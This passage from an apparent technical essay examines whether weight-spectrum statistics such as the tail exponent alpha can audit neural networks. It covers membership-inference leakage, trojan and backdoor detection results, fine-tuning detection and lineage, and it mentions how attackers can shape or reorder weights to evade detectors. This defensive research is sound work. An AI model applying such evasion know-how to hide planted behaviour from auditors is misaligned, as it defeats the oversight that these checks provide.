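A spectrum may still be useful even if it can't identify what a layer does. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that theories of very complex systems can predict patterns but not particular events. His main example, the theory of evolution by natural selection, can't predict which species will appear, but it rules out many things, such as horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals. Hayek accepted that such theories are harder to prove wrong, because they rule out less than theories that predict individual events.

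Martin and Mahoney speculate that all large, well-optimized networks will have heavy-tailed weights. An observer could test this prediction without finding out what any layer does. But it can be proved wrong only if the observer can tell whether a network is well optimized without looking at its spectrum. InceptionV3, for example, lacks a clear heavy tail, and one untested suggestion is that it was not fully optimized. If that is accepted without a test, any other exception could be explained away in the same way.

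Hayek's argument therefore gives some support to using heavy tails to detect organization, as long as the prediction can fail. It gives less support to using α to measure how much organization a layer contains, because a theory that predicts only that well-trained layers have heavy tails does not imply that a layer with α = 2.5 contains more organization than one with α = 3.

### Using a measurement before understanding it

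The thermometer is an encouraging precedent for a signature that is useful without an interpretation. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists established that heat is the motion of molecules. They could tell that one room was warmer than another, keep a process at a constant temperature and discover laws that later helped to explain heat. Engineers might likewise find α useful before anyone understands how networks store what they learn.

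Like a thermometer, α would need to be calibrated before it could be trusted. Thermometer makers marked the levels at which water freezes and boils. For α, an untrained matrix of the same shape could provide one reference point. Researchers could get others by training networks on artificial tasks for which they had chosen the number and strength of the patterns to learn.

Different ways of measuring the tail exponent α must also agree, but α currently depends on the shape of the matrix, the cut-off and the fitting method. It should not change when someone rescales a unit without affecting the network's outputs. Balancing the units and correcting for shape would remove two sources of disagreement, but analysts would still have to agree on a rule for choosing the cut-off.

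A network can have nearly the same α in two different states. In Prakash and Martin's modular addition network, α was almost equal before generalization and after the collapse, so an analyst would need a second measurement, such as the number of correlation traps, to tell the two states apart.

Equal steps on a measuring scale should correspond to equal changes in the quantity measured. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André Deluc tested this by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and checking whether a thermometer showed the expected intermediate temperature. Researchers could test α in a similar way by training otherwise identical networks with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random labels until each fits its training set perfectly. If α measures organization that helps with new data, it should change steadily as the share of true labels falls. If it hardly changes, it probably reflects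 how much data the network has fitted, whether or not there was a rule to learn. Researchers should then repeat the test on architectures they did not use to choose the method for fitting α.

The comparison with temperature has one serious weakness. Two objects in contact exchange heat until they reach the same temperature, whether or not anyone measures it. This gave early investigators good reason to believe that they were measuring a single quantity. Organization has no known equivalent of this process, so even if α passed every test of consistency, it might precisely measure something else, such as how far the weights have moved.

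Replacing a layer's trained weights with its starting weights is a partial substitute. The resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the network depends on what training put into that layer, which is close to the definition of organization used here. The test is imperfect because a network may store the same thing in two layers and lose little accuracy when either one is reset. But it doesn't involve the spectrum, so it can expose failures that consistency tests would miss. In Thamm and colleagues' lazy network, for example, it revealed useful learning that had hardly changed the layer's spectrum. A calibrated scale would have to account for such layers or come with a rule for recognizing where the scale doesn't apply.

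## Using weight spectra to audit a model

Nobody has yet calibrated a spectral scale for organization, but an auditor may not need one. A spectral test is useful if it picks out the models or layers that most deserve a closer look and takes less work than examining every one closely.

### What an auditor gains

The calculation needs only the model's weights, which helps when a model has no obvious test score, as Martin and colleagues point out. A chatbot's developers may track its perplexity, for example, but people ultimately have to judge its answers.

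Checking a model's weights usually takes little computing time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence community that ran competitions in finding sabotaged models. One team's weight-analysis program checked all the models in one round in about ten minutes. In another round, where it also computed eigenvalues for many matrices, it took 34 hours.

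The result also doesn't depend on how the model behaves during a test. A model with a secret trigger can pass every ordinary test because it misbehaves only when someone supplies the trigger, but its weights are the same whether or not the trigger is present. However, whoever built the model also controlled its weights. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can shape the weights to evade detection, and α is easy to manipulate because weights with different spectra can compute the same function.

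Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its spectrum. For a closed model, only the developer and any outside evaluators it gives access to can do this. A developer could publish the eigenvalues and keep the weights secret, but outsiders would have to trust that the numbers came from the model in use.

### Under-trained and damaged layers

WeightWatcher flags layers with an α below 2 or above about 6, and layers with correlation traps. Prakash and Martin ran it on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They found correlation traps in both models, along with what they call an unusual number of layers with an α below 2. They suggest that these anomalies may harm the models in unpredictable ways.

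They did not check whether the flagged layers are faulty, and an α below 2 is fairly common in released models. To support the suggestion, someone would have to show that the flagged layers cause errors, or that retraining them improves the model.

The flags have a mixed record in the few cases where researchers knew of a fault from other evidence. Correlation traps accompanied the collapse in both grokking experiments, and a high α flagged many layers of the poorly trained GPT. But Mason-Williams and colleagues ruined working networks with random layers, and some of those layers would have raised no flag.

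These cases don't show how often WeightWatcher flags a layer that has nothing wrong with it. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with a large α, and that a model with an α near 2 may still generalize poorly.

Martin and colleagues make the stronger claim that these statistics can reveal problems that training and test accuracy miss. This would be the most valuable use of the statistics, but it is hard to verify because the auditor needs independent evidence that a problem is real. Researchers could create known problems by training many copies of a network and damaging chosen layers in some of them. An analyst who doesn't know which layers were damaged would then try to find them from the spectra. The analyst's correct detections and false alarms would show how reliable this kind of audit is.

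### Leakage of training data

Some organizations train models on sensitive records inside secure facilities. Before releasing a model, they have to show that it doesn't disclose those records. The usual check is a membership inference attack, in which an auditor tries, as an attacker would, to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Preen and Smith tested whether WeightWatcher's statistics could predict how well such an attack would work.

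Preen and Smith used LiRA, a strong attack that tests whether a network was trained on a particular record. The attacker trains many networks similar to the audited one, some with the record in their training data and some without it, and measures each network's loss on the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group of losses and checks which curve better matches the audited network's loss. Preen and Smith trained 64 such networks for the attack, so a substitute that needs less computation would be useful.

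The audited models were 44 fully connected networks for each of two data sets, CIFAR-10 and Volkert. Volkert is a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features. Preen and Smith used 11 combinations of depth and width, from one hidden layer of 4,096 units to eight of 1,024 units each, and trained each combination with two learning rates, with and without weight decay.

They measured the attack's success in two ways. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record that was not used in training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the records not used in training.

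An attack can look weak by AUC and still be dangerous. Suppose an attack identifies 1.5% of the training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, it would flag 750 of the 50,000 training images and only 10 of the 10,000 test images, so nearly all the flagged images would be training images.

This table gives the rank correlation of each statistic with the two measures. A correlation of 1 means the attack always succeeds more on networks where the statistic is larger, and −1 means it always succeeds less.

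| Statistic | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.55 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

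Stable rank has the strongest correlation with AUC on CIFAR-10, ahead of the generalization gap, which auditors often use as an easily computed warning sign. But larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith think it mainly measures a network's capacity here. An auditor can read a network's width and depth from its file without computing any eigenvalues, and Preen and Smith do not report how well size alone predicts the attack's AUC. With only four networks per architecture, the correlations may largely reflect differences between big and small networks. They could also be affected by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across all the networks disappears or reverses within groups of them.

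The tail exponent does worse. It has almost no correlation with AUC on CIFAR-10 and a fairly strong one on Volkert, so an auditor wouldn't know how strong the correlation would be on a new data set.

On both data sets, smaller values of α and the log α-norm at least go with a higher true-positive rate, and so with more leakage. Heavy-tailed self-regularization treats smaller values as a sign of a better model, so an auditor could read the same small value as a sign of both better quality and worse privacy. The relationship is also weak, since the log α-norm and the generalization gap together account for only 19% of the variation in the logarithm of the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10, and 16% on Volkert.

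Preen and Smith also tested whether the statistics could identify vulnerable networks, defined as those with a true-positive rate above 1.5%. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a statistic ranks a vulnerable network as riskier than a safe one. The AUC for α was 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Volkert, and for the log α-norm it was 0.79 and 0.70. The generalization gap had AUCs of 0.47 and 0.79, and stable rank had 0.67 and 0.29, so each was worse than guessing on one data set.

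A screen that misorders a quarter of such pairs can't replace the attack, but it might help a facility with many candidate models decide which to attack first, if the result holds on new networks. Preen and Smith did not test their fitted models on held-out networks, and they did not study convolutional networks or transformers.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally except that it labels every picture with a certain small patch as a stop sign. In a typical TrojAI round, participants used a set of models labelled clean or poisoned to build a detector, and the organizers ran it on models the participants had not seen.

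One team, which included Michael Mahoney, computed many statistics for each layer, including the mean, extremes and spread of the weights, several norms, stable rank, the largest singular values and the entropy of the spectrum. The team then trained a standard classifier on the labelled models to learn which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor. The final report does not list α among the statistics, although Mahoney helped develop the theory behind it.

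Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used an even simpler method that doesn't involve eigenvalues. They subtracted the pretrained model's weights from those of each model fine-tuned from it, then rescaled each weight matrix. They picked the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from poisoned models and fitted a weighted sum of them. The table compares the two methods in four rounds. The last column is the best result from any competitor at the time of Huster and colleagues' paper.

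| Round | Task | AUC, weight statistics | AUC, linear classifier | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In three of these rounds, weights alone separated most poisoned models from clean ones. In round 13, the test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. The best entry in that round used trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. A real attacker may use a trigger that the auditor has not studied, so round 13 may be the most realistic of the four.

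Another experiment by Huster and colleagues suggests that detectors can succeed without using correlations between weights. In networks trained from random starting weights, hidden units can end up in any order, so a given position in a matrix means something different in each network. They solved this by sorting all the weights in each matrix from smallest to largest. Across four sets of such networks, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 1.0 without sorting and from 0.87 to 1.0 with it.

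Sorting the weights keeps their values but discards their arrangement, as random shuffling does. These backdoors therefore left traces in the sizes of individual weights, and an auditor who looked only for correlations could have missed them.

The overall size of the weights is not enough to identify a poisoned network either. In one round, the average Frobenius norms of clean and poisoned networks overlapped so much that classifying by them was no more accurate than chance, although poisoned networks might be expected to have larger weights because a small trigger has to produce a large effect. A classifier that used the norm of each matrix separately reached 64% accuracy.

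Some tests look for a specific mechanism. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test for classifiers with a trigger that works on any input. Such a classifier has to assign a much wider range of inputs to the attacker's chosen class than to the other classes. If the last layer's inputs cannot be negative, this tends to make the weights leading to that class unusually large and positive. The test adds up the weights for each class and checks whether one total is an outlier. It detected 98% of more than 650 poisoned models, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of clean ones. The outlier also shows which class to investigate, but the mechanism requires a separate output for each class.

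These methods have two practical limits. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture, which is feasible for small classifiers but very expensive for large language models. Reese and colleagues also found that detection became less accurate as models grew, possibly because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. They are cautious about this trend because larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from the same number of examples.

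A model can acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training images, a classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They make it harder to decide whether an alarm is correct, because a flaw nobody planted can be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

### Unwanted fine-tuning

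When a model is fine-tuned from a public base model, the auditor can subtract the base model's weights and study only the change. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) did this for language models in *Watch the Weights*. For each layer, they took the changes in the Attention-Output and Down-Projection matrices and found the 20 output directions with the largest singular values in each. They propose that these directions correspond to what fine-tuning taught the model.

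They then ran ordinary conversations through the model and recorded how closely its activations aligned with each direction. If a later prompt produces an alignment outside the recorded range, the method flags the prompt and widens the range.

The false-alarm rate falls as more ordinary prompts widen the ranges. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 prompts. Real rates can be much lower because one unusual prompt may fall outside many ranges at once.

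In tests on backdoored models, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses in eight of nine setups, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were already common in the ordinary conversations. Detection improved greatly when they used different words. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, which observes only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so access to the weights was a large advantage.

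The method was less consistent with unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of those about dangerous biology and computer security in another model.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to investigate three released models without looking for a particular fault. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those that aligned most strongly with each direction, and had another language model describe what the conversations had in common. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji. On 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But OLMo's published fine-tuning data includes a fair amount of political content, and the language model labelled none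 of OLMo's directions as political, so an auditor can't assume that a subject without a direction was absent from the training data.

This method uses individual singular vectors, not the shape of the tail, and someone has to interpret them with the help of text. It needs no fine-tuning data, but it needs conversations, and an open-ended audit can't discover a trigger that doesn't appear in them. It also works best when the base model's weights are available. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

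A different approach asks whether an update looks like a normal one. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, repeatedly trained and fine-tuned image classifiers on clean data and measured how much each layer changed. These measurements give an average change μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the changes usually vary together. For a new update with changes d, they computed

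D² = (d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ),

which is large if the update differs from the clean ones by more than they usually differ from one another. With a threshold on D², they classified 95% of updates correctly across four data sets and eight kinds of attack. Accuracy fell to 89% when the model had gone through several clean updates since the reference was made.

Despite the title, the "spectra" in this work are histograms of the values inside the network as it processes clean test data, not eigenvalues, so the test requires data. But the comparison with clean updates would work equally well for statistics of the weights, and an auditor could try it with α or the singular values of the weight change.

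None of these studies shows that tail statistics reveal a model's goals or whether it is deceptive. The backdoor experiments, in which the researchers knew what behaviour had been planted and how, come closest. Even there, the successful methods used labelled examples, individual weights or singular vectors rather than tail statistics.

### Lineage

An auditor may also want to know whether a developer built a model from someone else's. None of the studies above tests whether a spectrum can show this. If the suspected parent's weights are available, the natural first step is to subtract them from the model's. Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight by about 1% of the weights' typical size. The Frobenius norm of the difference is then about 1% of the parent's norm. For two unrelated models with weights of the same typical size, the figure would be about 141%, because the variances add.

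A developer who wanted to hide the model's origin could reorder the hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction useless. Reordering doesn't affect singular values, so a spectrum has an advantage here, but unrelated matrices can have very similar spectra. For example, in two independent noise matrices with 1,600 rows and 400 columns, the eigenvalues are about 0.005 apart on average. Because neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, the hundredth-largest eigenvalue of one matrix typically differs from that of the other by only about one gap. A random change of 1% to the weights of one matrix would move its hundredth-largest eigenvalue by roughly a tenth of a gap.

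An auditor might be able to distinguish a copy from an unrelated model by closely comparing the full list of eigenvalues. The tail exponent α is too similar across models for this purpose, since it is between 2 and 4 for most layers in released models. Rescaling individual units would disguise even the full list, unless the auditor balanced the units first. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of this works on real fine-tuned models.

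### Why most flagged models may be clean

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a test catches 90% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
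| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are compromised. A flag still raises the probability that a model is compromised from 1% to about 15%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%.

This problem is less visible in competitions because so many of the models in them are poisoned. If half the models were poisoned, about 95% of the same test's flags would be correct. If only 1 model in 100 were poisoned, only about 20% of the last-layer test's flags would be correct, even at its published rates of 98% detection and 4% false alarms.

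Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct much more than catching the last few compromised models does. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase that share from 15% to 17%, while lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it to 48%.

A second test can also remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that trigger inversion confirms 80% of the compromised models among the 585 and wrongly confirms 2% of the clean ones. That leaves 72 compromised models and about 10 clean ones, so 88% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which two statistics computed from the same spectrum probably would not.

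### A defensible procedure

An audit should start with a reference set of sibling models, which have the same architecture as the audited model and a similar training history. The usual bands for α don't account for a layer's shape or position, and a trend among models of one design can reverse when different designs are pooled (Simpson's paradox). Comparing the model with its siblings removes much of this uncertainty. For an audit of an update, the best siblings are updates of the same base model on data that the auditor trusts.

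Training siblings of a large language model may cost too much, but a developer can instead use earlier versions of the model and its own previous fine-tuning runs. Outsiders can sometimes use public fine-tuned versions. For Llama-2 7B, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 available for download in July 2025. Nobody has checked that all of these are clean, and they serve many different purposes, but they would at least show how much ordinary fine-tuning varies.

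The auditor then computes the same statistics for every model and for the shuffled control, using the same settings, including the rule for where the tail begins. In a search for backdoors, the auditor should also keep the statistics of individual weights, since Huster and colleagues found strong signals in sorted weights.

The auditor should also choose the threshold before looking at the model under audit. Otherwise it is too easy to find a statistic or layer that looks suspicious. A simple rule is to flag a model if its score is more extreme than that of every clean sibling. With 20 siblings, a clean model drawn from the same population has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being flagged. Lowering this false-alarm rate to 1% takes 99 siblings.

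The threshold should apply to one score for the whole model. A language model with 32 layers and seven matrices in each has 224 matrices, so a 5% false-alarm rate per matrix would produce about 11 flags in a clean model. The auditor could score the model by its largest deviation from the siblings in any matrix, score each sibling the same way, and compare the scores. The location of the largest deviation then shows where to look.

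The auditor can use clean siblings to estimate how often the test raises false alarms. Estimating how often it misses a fault requires some siblings with planted faults of the kind the audit is meant to find, such as a layer trained on too little data or a backdoor with a known trigger. Some of these faults should differ from the ones used to design the test, because a detector can do badly when the test models change, as happened in round 13.

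A flag should lead to further tests, which depend on the question. For a possibly damaged layer, the auditor can replace its weights with those of the base model or an earlier version and measure whether the model improves. For suspected fine-tuning, the top singular vectors of the weight change can suggest behaviours to test with prompts. For a suspected backdoor, Reese and colleagues propose using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm the result. The second step is useful because it can recover a trigger that other people can test, while the weight score gives only a degree of suspicion.

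The auditor should have the same follow-up tests run on a random sample of unflagged models, without telling the testers which models were flagged. If the tests find faults as often in the unflagged models as in the flagged ones, the spectral screen has not helped to find faulty models.
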